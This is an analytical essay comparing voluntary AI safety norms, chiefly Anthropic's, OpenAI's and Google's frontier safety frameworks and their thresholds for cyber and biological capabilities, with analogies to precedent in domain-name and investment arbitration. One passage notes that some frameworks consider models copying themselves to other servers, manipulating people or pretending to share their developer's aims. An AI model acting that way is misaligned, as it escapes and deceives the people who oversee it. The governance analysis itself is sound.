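# Consistency and precedent in voluntary AI safety norms: company frameworks, model contracts and standards bodies

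## What are these voluntary norms, and what would make them consistent?

Voluntary AI safety norms are rules for the development and use of AI that no legislature has imposed. Companies that build advanced AI systems publish policies on how they test those systems for dangerous capabilities and how they respond to the results. Lawyers draft contract clauses on the same matters, and standards bodies, which produce technical standards through a formal consensus procedure, issue documents on how to manage AI. These groups work separately, and no authority reconciles what they write. Courts face a related difficulty because many judges decide similar cases over many years. They keep their decisions roughly consistent through precedent, which treats an earlier decision as a reason to decide a similar case the same way. Voluntary norms have no such practice by default, and they already conflict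 on points of substance.

Suppose testers at OpenAI and Anthropic each find that a new model, given software tools, can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and write working attacks on them without human help. This result would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards to match. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) would not oblige it to halt, because the result would not by itself cross any of the policy's thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it requires stronger safeguards. Version 3.4, of July 2026, has four thresholds: help for people with basic training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help for well-resourced teams in making novel ones, AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes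 work, and automated research and development. None concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it would have to publish a risk analysis if it released a model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed.

Half of this case has happened. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it confirmed this in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. OpenAI paused only some of its work in response. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the latest models intended for release, and a hold on the largest planned training run. Some Astra work continued under new security rules while much of the rest waited. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to Astra and partly to a July security incident involving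 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The halt in the 2025 text lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI also decides when it has done so.

How much these differences matter is debatable. Anthropic gives a reason to worry about them, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. But in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, Pasqua values non-binding rules as a "living laboratory" in which people can try out ideas before legislators write them into law. Trying out different ideas requires some variation between rules. Companies could also agree on a weak rule as easily as on a strong one.

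### Who writes the norms, who can change them, and what follows a breach

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. The developer writes the policy and can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

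Enforcement is internal too. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises to investigate, correct any breaches it confirms and update its board every quarter. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the policy gives no outsider the power to impose a penalty. In the October 2024 entry of its public revision log, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It judged the risk to be minimal and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The company that missed the deadline therefore also assessed the lapse and changed the rule, though the change may well have been sensible.

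A model contract is a template contract or clause written for many parties to reuse ("model" here does not mean an AI model). A law firm, a trade association or a public agency typically drafts it. The drafter can revise the template, but revisions do not ordinarily change contracts already signed. The parties to a contract can alter the wording before they sign, but afterward neither can change the terms alone unless the contract allows it. A breach has firmer consequences than a breach of a company's own policy, because the injured party can seek damages in court or, in serious cases, end the contract. Normally only the parties have these remedies, so a bystander harmed by the AI system would usually have to rely on another area of law. Anthropic already links its contracts to its framework by requiring the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships,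 for consistency with the company's policy.

Standards bodies' documents are harder for any one company to change. At ISO and IEC, the international organisations that jointly publish many computing standards, committees of experts draft the text and national member bodies vote on it. Changing a published standard takes another round of formal procedure. ISO does not penalise a firm that ignores a voluntary standard. But if the firm is certified, the independent body that issued the certificate can suspend or withdraw it, and customers who insist on certification may leave.

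These instruments are new to AI safety. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of company frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The first international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, also dates from 2023.

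Lawyers call norms of this sort soft law, which Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* defines as programmes that create substantial expectations but that the government cannot directly enforce. The term applies regardless of who wrote the norm, and the public sector created more than a third of the 634 AI programmes that researchers at Arizona State University found from the years 2001 to 2019. *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same database, counts 60 standards and 16 certification or voluntary programmes among them. Only about 30% of the 634 had any publicly mentioned means of enforcement or implementation. Where the state does not enforce, compliance depends on incentives, such as a firm's wish to head off stricter legislation, qualify for insurance or protect its reputation.

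The label "voluntary" is imprecise because some of these norms can become legally binding. A model contract is soft law until two parties sign it, after which a court will enforce it between them. California has also made some company frameworks binding through Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) to publish a framework and comply with it.

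### Four levels of consistency

Two norms are consistent when they agree, which they can do in their terms, their thresholds, their procedures or the decisions that people reach under them. Terms agree when the same word has the same meaning in both texts. The word "critical" already differs between frameworks. OpenAI reserves it for capabilities that open up a new kind of threat, whereas Google DeepMind bases its whole framework on "Critical Capability Levels". Thresholds agree when the same capability triggers stronger safeguards under both norms. Procedures cover who runs the tests and how often, who reviews the evidence and who signs off. Decisions agree when the same evidence leads to the same outcome.

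The rules on biological weapons show that companies can agree at one level and differ at the next. Anthropic sets a threshold at AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. OpenAI sets its High threshold at a model that gives meaningful help to "novices", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. The two companies seem to have much the same person in mind. One small difference is that OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic names no baseline year for this threshold.

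The procedures differ much more. OpenAI ties its check to a model's release. A model that crosses the High threshold may not be released until its safeguards meet a matching standard. Anthropic commits to maintaining protections it already has in place. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of all its publicly deployed models, in which it argues that these protections are sufficient. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. The board and the Trust must also approve it if it relies heavily on the point that other developers' systems pose the danger anyway. Anthropic's main review is therefore periodic, although a significantly more capable release calls for an extra analysis.

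Even if they followed identical procedures, two careful committees could reach different decisions from the same test scores, because both thresholds depend on judgements of degree ("significantly", "meaningful"). Anthropic has described this difficulty with another threshold, the one for automated AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence now took more subjective assessments than it would like. Conversely, two developers with quite different thresholds may both decide to hold back the same sort of model.

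### Precedent, copying, divergence and drift

Precedent is supposed to make decisions agree. A precedent is binding if later deciders must follow it, as a trial court in a common-law country must follow the rulings of the courts above it. It is persuasive if they may depart from it but still treat it as a reason. OpenAI's handling of Astra somewhat resembles persuasive precedent. When OpenAI warned that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, it pointed back to June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and it had strengthened safeguards and expanded testing, and wrote that it was "applying the same principle here". This is a weak precedent, because the company was following itself and nobody could have held it to the earlier decision.

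Copying a text is different, because a drafter can take over wording or a procedure without knowing how anyone has applied it. OpenAI notes in a footnote to its 2025 framework that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, which set out what a model can do and how the company guards against it, parallel those in Anthropic's policy. The idea for a document passed between the two companies without any ruling on a particular model. A copy also doesn't change when the original does. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and organised its reporting around Risk Reports, so OpenAI's parallel is with a version that Anthropic has replaced.

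Divergence is a difference between two norms at one moment, such as the one over cyberattacks. Drift is a change over time in what a norm says, or in how people apply it, that moves it away from its earlier meaning or from related norms. Anthropic's term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) has drifted. In the 2023 policy it referred to both models and their safeguards, but from October 2024 it referred only to safeguards. In version 3.4, Anthropic uses it for the protections it currently has in place, and no longer to define what future models will need. A reader comparing a sentence about ASL-3 from 2023 with one from 2026 could easily think they were about the same thing.

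A company's practice can change while its written policy stays the same. Before the October 2024 revision, Anthropic had replaced the autonomy tests specified in its policy with others it considered stronger, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first. Norms can also drift because a company revises the text to fix problems. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic reworked its threshold for automated research more than once. It first made clear that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. It later excluded the case in which AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Each change may have improved the rule, but anyone still relying on the old wording was then out of date. The company has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

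### What can tie one norm to another

A link is anything that makes one norm depend on another. The table lists the kinds of link from weakest to strongest, according to how much someone would lose by departing from the linked norm.

| Link | How it works |
|---|---|
| Shared wording | Two texts use the same words, and neither mentions the other. |
| Citation | One text names another as a source or parallel, without adopting its requirements. |
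| Crosswalk | A table matches the provisions of one framework or standard to those of another. |
| Normative reference | A standard cites a document and so makes it part of its own requirements; a dated reference fixes one edition, an undated one follows the latest. |
| Certification | An outside body checks an organisation against a norm and can refuse or withdraw a certificate. |
| Contractual duty | One party promises another to follow a norm, and the other can sue over a breach. |
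| Legal duty | A law requires someone to follow a norm, and the state can enforce it. |

The order is approximate, since a certificate that every large customer demands may constrain a firm more than a contract that nobody would bother to litigate. Links also go out of date. METR's comparison works as a crosswalk because it sets extracts from the companies' frameworks beside matching provisions of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and of Senate Bill 53. But its December 2025 edition describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

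A link's effect on consistency also depends on what it connects. The Californian statute creates a legal duty, the strongest kind of link in the table, but it binds each large developer to its own framework. Two companies can therefore comply in full even if their frameworks prescribe different responses to the same dangerous model.

One of Anthropic's commitments depends on what other companies do, regardless of what their published texts require. The table does not show this link. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and to delay its own development and deployment as needed until it can. Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is strong enough.

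## How alike are the companies' safety frameworks?

The published safety frameworks share an outline, but the companies fill it in differently. Even where two companies cover the same danger, the same test result can cross one company's threshold but not the other's.

### Nine common elements

The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison checks twelve frameworks for nine elements. The table gives the count for each element and names the companies whose frameworks lack it. "Model weights" are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

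| Element | Present in | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
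| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | None |

Six companies' frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's contains four. The elements that all twelve frameworks share can require little of a company, since a promise to revise the policy from time to time is compatible with almost any policy. Fewer companies commit to the more demanding elements, such as stopping development or working hard to find out the worst a model can do.

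The frameworks also overlap in the threats they cover, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some consider whether a model could copy itself to other servers and keep itself running, manipulate people on a large scale, or pretend to share its developer's aims.

METR singles out four companies as unusual. Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains rather than focusing solely on catastrophes. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and Nvidia's includes unlawful discrimination at scale. xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, standard tests that give a numerical score, whereas most companies describe their thresholds in words. Numerical thresholds are easier for outsiders to check, but in October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing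 that such tests could miss new risks or trigger a threshold too early.

The comparison includes only companies that have published a framework. Twenty companies made the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not published one by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The industry is therefore less uniform than the twelve frameworks suggest.

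Some of the counts may also be out of date, because Google and Anthropic have since replaced the versions that METR read. Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, although it would "strongly consider" pausing in others. Readers could disagree about whether that still counts as a condition for halting development.

### Scores on 65 criteria

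*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has yet described. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

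The scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 51% overall.

If all twelve companies had made the same commitments, the median and the ceiling would be equal. They are 33 percentage points apart, and even Anthropic is 17 points below the ceiling, so the stronger commitments are scattered across the industry. Each has already been accepted by at least one company, which makes it harder for the others to call it impractical. But a company that matched the best current practice in every area would still earn only about half the available marks.

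The gap between the median and the ceiling varies widely by dimension. In risk governance the median was 20% and the ceiling 75%, while in risk analysis and evaluation they were 17% and 28%. The companies are therefore most alike in risk analysis and evaluation, but largely because none of their frameworks contains much of it. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This kind of similarity is little help in predicting what a company will do.

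The ceiling is also a maximum, so one unusually thorough company can raise it on any criterion, which makes the gap a poor guide to how far apart two typical companies are. Equal scores don't imply equal commitments either, because two companies could both score 18% by meeting entirely different criteria. Measuring similarity directly would require comparing the companies criterion by criterion, which is possible because Stelling and colleagues published a score and supporting quotations for all 780 combinations of company and criterion.

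A score of a policy's text cannot show what a company does, because the company may ignore a detailed policy or take precautions that aren't in it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several measures the company introduced after the Hugging Face incident. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, so a score of that text cannot reflect these changes.

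Companies also divide their commitments between documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. A reader who compares only one document per company may therefore overestimate how much their commitments differ.

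Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave the most important decisions, including whether to pause, to the company's discretion.

### Three companies' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

The differences are easier to see in one threshold than in a whole framework. Help with chemical or biological weapons is a good threshold to compare because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat it as a central danger and each sets two levels for it. The wording below comes from Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's version 2 of April 2025, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). METR's *Published company policies* still listed Anthropic's version as the newest in November 2026. Constantin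 (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was working on a replacement for its text.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | Known weapons: the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. | High: the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables novices to create known threats. | Tracked Capability Level: the model helps "low to medium resourced actors", creating a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". |
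| Higher level | Novel weapons: the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit from a small number of world-leading specialists. | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or with tools completes the whole making of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. | Critical Capability Level: the model helps the same actors enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. |
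| Evidence | Capability tests and any other relevant evidence, set out in a Risk Report. Anthropic fixes no test or score in advance. | Automated tests with scores set in advance as warning signs, then deeper studies if needed and an overall judgement. | "Early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold meant to flag the Critical level before a model reaches it, then expert analysis as needed. |
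| Safeguards | Lower: filters on dangerous requests, access controls, attempts to break the safeguards, and security controls. Higher: protections at least as strong, applied to more uses. | Lower: security controls and, before external release, misuse safeguards, both to the High standard. Higher: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards to a Critical standard. | Both: safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk before external release. Critical level only: a safety case as well, and a recommended security level. |
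| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. | The leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees. | "The appropriate governance function", which Google does not name there. |

The three companies define their two levels differently. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the lower level covers known weapons and people with modest training, while the higher level mainly covers novel weapons. Google's two levels cover the same actors but differ in the amount of harm. Google's Critical level is therefore closer to the lower level at the other two companies. Google has no separate level for a strong team that wants to design a novel weapon.

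Google also classifies people by their resources, while Anthropic and OpenAI classify them by their training. The two approaches would put a graduate student with no money, or a rich group with no scientists, in different categories of danger.

How much help a model gives depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a baseline that has no generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so help those models already gave would not count. The choice of year matters more as AI improves. A developer that compared each model with its predecessor could find a small increase every time and never cross a threshold, which a fixed year prevents.

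The three companies' frameworks cover different weapons. Google's levels include radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's current thresholds do not. OpenAI treats those weapons as a "research category", which means that it studies the danger and would heighten its safeguards in consultation with the US government, but has set no High or Critical level. The other companies that METR quotes differ from these three in how they describe who might misuse a model. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes someone with only introductory experience in biology, and Meta refers to small cells of people with low or moderate skill.

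### One test result under three frameworks

Suppose each of the three companies tests a new model and gets the same result. Volunteers with undergraduate science degrees try to write a workable plan for making a known biological agent. Of those with only the search tools of 2021, 20% succeed, compared with 50% of those who also have the model with its safeguards switched off. Specialists estimate that an attack with this agent could kill several hundred people. The model does not help design new agents and cannot operate laboratory equipment.

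OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would probably find that the model had reached the High level, because the volunteers count as novices, the agent is a known threat, and the model more than doubled their success rate. The wording of the High level sets no minimum size for the threat, and OpenAI is also concerned about attacks becoming more frequent. This weakens the objection that the thresholds are supposed to track severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the leadership accepted the finding, the company could not release the model until its safeguards met the High standard, though it could continue development under strict security.

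Google would have to decide whether several hundred deaths were "severe" or only "significant". If it chose "significant", the model would reach the Tracked level. Google would then have to build safeguards, assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable before a wide release, but it would not have to write a safety case.

Anthropic would probably find that the model had not crossed any threshold. Its threshold for known weapons requires serious potential for catastrophic damage, and the company generally uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme dangers, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Several hundred deaths would be terrible, but not on that scale. Anthropic might well apply its usual protections even though this threshold would not require them.

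If the agent could start an epidemic and kill millions of people, the model would cross the lower threshold at Anthropic, the High level at OpenAI and the Critical level at Google. All three companies would probably still release it, with filters, monitoring and limits on who could use its riskiest capabilities, so the outcomes might be more alike than the rules. OpenAI and Google would have to judge these safeguards adequate before a wide release. Anthropic would have to maintain its protections and defend them in its next Risk Report or an extra analysis.

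The labels would be misleading, however, because Google would call the model's capability "critical" and OpenAI would call it "high". Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, also uses "high" for help given to someone with a scientific education who wants to make a known weapon. If the model significantly lowered the barriers for people with little skill, Microsoft would raise the rating to "critical". OpenAI would keep it at "high", because its "critical" level requires a novel threat or a model that can do the whole job itself. OpenAI would restrict the release of a model rated "high", but would stop development at "critical".

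The example also assumes that all three companies would have the same evidence, which they may not. If a model scored below the thresholds set in advance for OpenAI's automated tests, the advisory group could decide that it was not High, and the trial with volunteers might never happen. Google carries out a full assessment before a new model's first external release, but may skip it for low-risk deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

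A shared outline can hide these differences because a threshold has several parts that a company can set independently: who receives the help, what the help adds to, how much harm would follow, and how strong the evidence must be. METR's count records only whether a framework has capability thresholds, so a company could change any of these parts without changing its entry.

### When a competitor has already released a similar model

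All three companies let their decisions depend partly on what others have released. For example, if a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google could treat this as a reason to accept more of the remaining risk, because its own release would add less danger.

OpenAI could lower its requirements only under stricter conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm that the competitor had released such a model, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic could similarly argue that it adds little to the risk, but it would need approval from the board and the Trust to rely heavily on that argument.

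These clauses link the frameworks in practice even where the texts share no wording. Through this link, one careless release can give every other company a reason to relax its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the competitor limits this effect but does not remove it, because a company can lower its standards as a competitor lowers its own and still be the more protective of the two.

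### The Frontier Model Forum and shared terms

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, has tried to give companies a common vocabulary. In 2024 it published an overview of the components of safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues group this overview with METR's work because both describe the frameworks without scoring them. The Forum's 2025 technical reports cover defining risks and thresholds, assessing capabilities and choosing safeguards.

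The companies use the Forum's work. Google cites the technical reports as part of the wider discussion that informed its framework, along with British government guidance and pages from METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI says that it takes feedback from industry bodies such as the Forum, where appropriate, when it decides which capabilities to track. Neither company identifies a threshold it took from the Forum, so it is hard to say how much of the resemblance is due to the reports. Some of the resemblance has other origins. For example, OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one influence on its five criteria for tracking a capability.

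So far, the frameworks mostly share the steps in their process. Google describes the core of such frameworks as identifying dangerous levels of capability, detecting when a model reaches them, preparing safeguards and involving outsiders where appropriate. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks include most of these steps. But the three companies still name their levels differently and use different definitions of the people, comparisons and harms involved.

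The companies' security recommendations are easier to compare precisely because both Google and Anthropic refer to a scale of security levels for protecting model weights, published by RAND, an American research organisation. For its Critical level for these weapons, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests that the whole industry would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level, although it doesn't commit to reaching that level alone. Readers can see that the two recommendations are far apart and ask whether the different threats justify the gap. Neither company uses a comparable scale for how much a model helps a would-be attacker, so readers have to compare the adjectives each company uses to describe that help.

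Even frameworks that use the RAND scale can apply it differently. Google adopts the goals of each level but not the concrete measures that RAND lists as benchmarks. RAND cautions that these benchmarks are not a complete standard.

### Different products and different views of risk

Companies can reply that their frameworks differ because their products do, which is plausible for several of the outliers. Cohere sells language models mainly to businesses, for which insecure code or unlawful discrimination may be a more immediate problem than a pandemic. Magic wrote its policy with coding models in mind, so its focus on cyberattacks and automated AI research makes sense. Nvidia assigns risks according to a model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Forcing all of these companies to use one list of thresholds could create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

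Differences can also come from honest disagreement about the risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the category does not fit its definition of severe harm. Google's framework has a level for harmful manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. Google doesn't recommend stronger security for models that could help with cyberattacks because it expects defenders to adapt and thinks tighter security would hold back innovation too much. This reasoning is open to dispute, but it is at least public. While the science is this uncertain, a single shared view of the risks could put the same mistake in every company's framework.

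The reply is much weaker for the thresholds in the table. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell general-purpose assistants to the public, and an attacker could choose any of them. Nothing about the products explains why one company should compare its model with the tools of 2021 and another with a world without generative AI, or why several hundred deaths should count under one threshold but not another. Anthropic acknowledges that "one actor's view" of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and suggests that standards bodies, auditors or other independent organisations could review developers' arguments.

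The companies also say that uneven protection is less effective. Google writes that some of its safeguards would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. If Google blocks a dangerous request but a competitor's equally capable model answers it, the block barely hinders the attacker.

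## Can a decision under a voluntary framework become a precedent?

Companies whose written thresholds differ could still treat similar models alike if each took account of how the others decided earlier cases. Private arbitrators often do this even though no court requires it. AI companies have now published several reasoned decisions about their own models, so readers can check whether they do it too.

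### What precedent needs when nobody has to follow it

A past decision helps people make later ones only if they know the reasons for it. If a company announces only that a model fell below a threshold, another company can't tell which facts mattered or whether its own model differs on them. Whoever makes a decision therefore has to publish the reasons as well as the result. Others also have to be able to find the decision, which is hard if it's deep in a long technical document with no index. And the new case must resemble the old one closely enough for the old reasons to apply.

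Incentives also affect whether a decision becomes a precedent. People who expect to decide more cases have more reason to settle on an approach and keep to it than someone who decides only once. Deciders must also stand to lose something, such as future appointments or customers' trust, if they ignore an earlier decision without explaining why.

*Toward a Theory of Precedent in Arbitration* (2010) treats arbitration as a possible source of "robust systems of privately made law". It also describes lawyers' traditional view that arbitration is an unlikely source of precedent, because arbitrators settle one dispute for the parties who hired them.

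A decision-maker may follow an earlier decision for reasons other than authority. Copying saves the effort of working out the answer again. The earlier decision is also evidence, since whoever made it may have run better tests. Following it protects the decision-maker's reputation, because critics find it harder to blame someone for a choice that respected peers also made. Sometimes people mainly need to agree on an answer, as with which side of the road to drive on. The first published answer can then become a focal point, the option everyone expects everyone else to choose.

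These are sensible reasons, but together they can entrench a mistake. Suppose five review teams decide, one after another, whether the same kind of model is dangerous. Before any tests, danger and safety are equally likely, and each team's own tests give the right answer 70% of the time. Each team can see earlier teams' conclusions but not their evidence. If the second team's tests disagree with the first team's conclusion, the evidence is equally strong on both sides, and the second team may well break the tie by following the earlier decision. Its decision then gives the third team no new information, so if the third team's tests also disagree, it faces the same tie. If every team breaks ties this way, all five copy the first, and all five are wrong 30% of the time. If they had decided independently and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong only about 16% of the time.

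In what economists call an information cascade, teams follow earlier decisions instead of relying on their own evidence. A long line of matching decisions is therefore weak evidence that the first one was right, unless later teams re-examined the facts. Published reasons help to prevent cascades because a second team that can see the first team's tests were inconclusive can give its own tests more weight.

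### Domain-name panels follow one another

Cybersquatters register internet addresses that contain other people's trademarks, often to sell the addresses to the trademark owners or to profit from confused visitors. In 1999 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, designed a procedure for these disputes. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, adopted it as the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP). A trademark owner must show that the address is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no right or legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel of one or three outside experts decides the case and can order the transfer of the address.

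The UDRP has no strict doctrine of binding precedent, as WIPO acknowledges, but its panels "strive for consistency with prior decisions". They often point out that an earlier case had similar facts, or explain what makes the new case different. WIPO's reason is that the system would lose credibility if the parties could not reasonably anticipate the result.

The procedure meets the conditions for precedent unusually well. Panels apply the same three tests repeatedly, and WIPO has handled more than 80,000 cases. ICANN requires the organisations that run the proceedings to publish the decisions. CircleID (2018), a website about internet infrastructure, argued that easily accessible databases encourage people to rely on past rulings, and that this reliance builds a body of case law. A complaint that fails one of the three tests fails altogether, but some panels rule on the other two anyway to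 guide future parties and panels.

WIPO also summarises panel views. It published its first overview in 2005, after 7,000 cases, to "maximize the consistency" of the system.

The current edition, version 3.1, cites more than 1,400 decisions by nearly 300 panellists, up from about 800 decisions in the 2017 edition. WIPO has based every edition on its own cases, so it is partly assessing its own system when it reports that the consensus views of 2017 have stayed very stable.

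Agreement took a long time even so. Levine's *How Did a UDRP Jurisprudence Come to be Built* describes panellists diverging from 2000 until about 2014, though less and less as they came to see the need for order. One early split concerned addresses that combine a trademark with an insult, such as a company's name followed by "sucks". Some panels doubted that anyone would confuse these with the company's own address. O'Raghallaigh's *The domain-dispute bible updated* reports that this minority view had nearly vanished by the second overview, in 2011. Panels also departed from some earlier rulings. Levine notes that they rejected outlying decisions and some discredited legal theories, which they could do because the reasoning was public.

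Similar cases can still end differently. CircleID's *Differing UDRP Decisions Show That Facts Matter* (2017) describes four complaints that the operator of a large American bank filed over the trademark HSA BANK, all against sites that earned money from links to competing services. The bank won two and lost two, despite having won more than 30 earlier disputes. The article's title attributes the results to the facts, but even if that is right, a long record of wins did not ensure that the bank would win again.

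### Investment tribunals split over Argentina

Tribunals that hear claims by foreign investors against states also cite one another, with less success. Many of these cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. *Conversations Across Cases* (2008) reports that tribunals rely on earlier decisions whenever they can, and *The Role of Precedent in Investment Treaty Arbitration* finds regular references to earlier cases without any formal doctrine of precedent. Many awards are public, and *Precedent and Control* links their publication to greater public scrutiny.

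Argentina's economic collapse strained this practice. In January 2002 the government ended gas companies' right to calculate tariffs in dollars, and the peso then lost most of its value. CMS and LG&E, two American investors in Argentine gas companies, brought separate claims under the same treaty between the United States and Argentina. Argentina pleaded necessity in both. The treaty allowed measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. Customary international law also excuses a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, unless the state helped cause the peril.

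In May 2005 the CMS tribunal rejected the defence and awarded CMS about $133 million. It found that the crisis was severe but fell short of total collapse, and that Argentina had contributed to it. In October 2006 the LG&E tribunal accepted the defence for the period from December 2001 to April 2003 and excused Argentina from paying for losses in those months. Both cases arose from the same crisis and under the same treaty, and one arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals.

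Later events suggest how a doubtful decision can persist. In 2007 the tribunals in Enron and Sempra also rejected the defence. That September a committee reviewing the CMS award found errors of law in how the tribunal had handled the treaty's clause, but it had no power to overturn the award on that ground. In 2010 other committees annulled the Sempra award and the part of the Enron award that rejected the defence. The same arbitrator, Francisco Orrego Vicuña, chaired all three tribunals, so this was not purely a case of later tribunals deferring to an earlier one.

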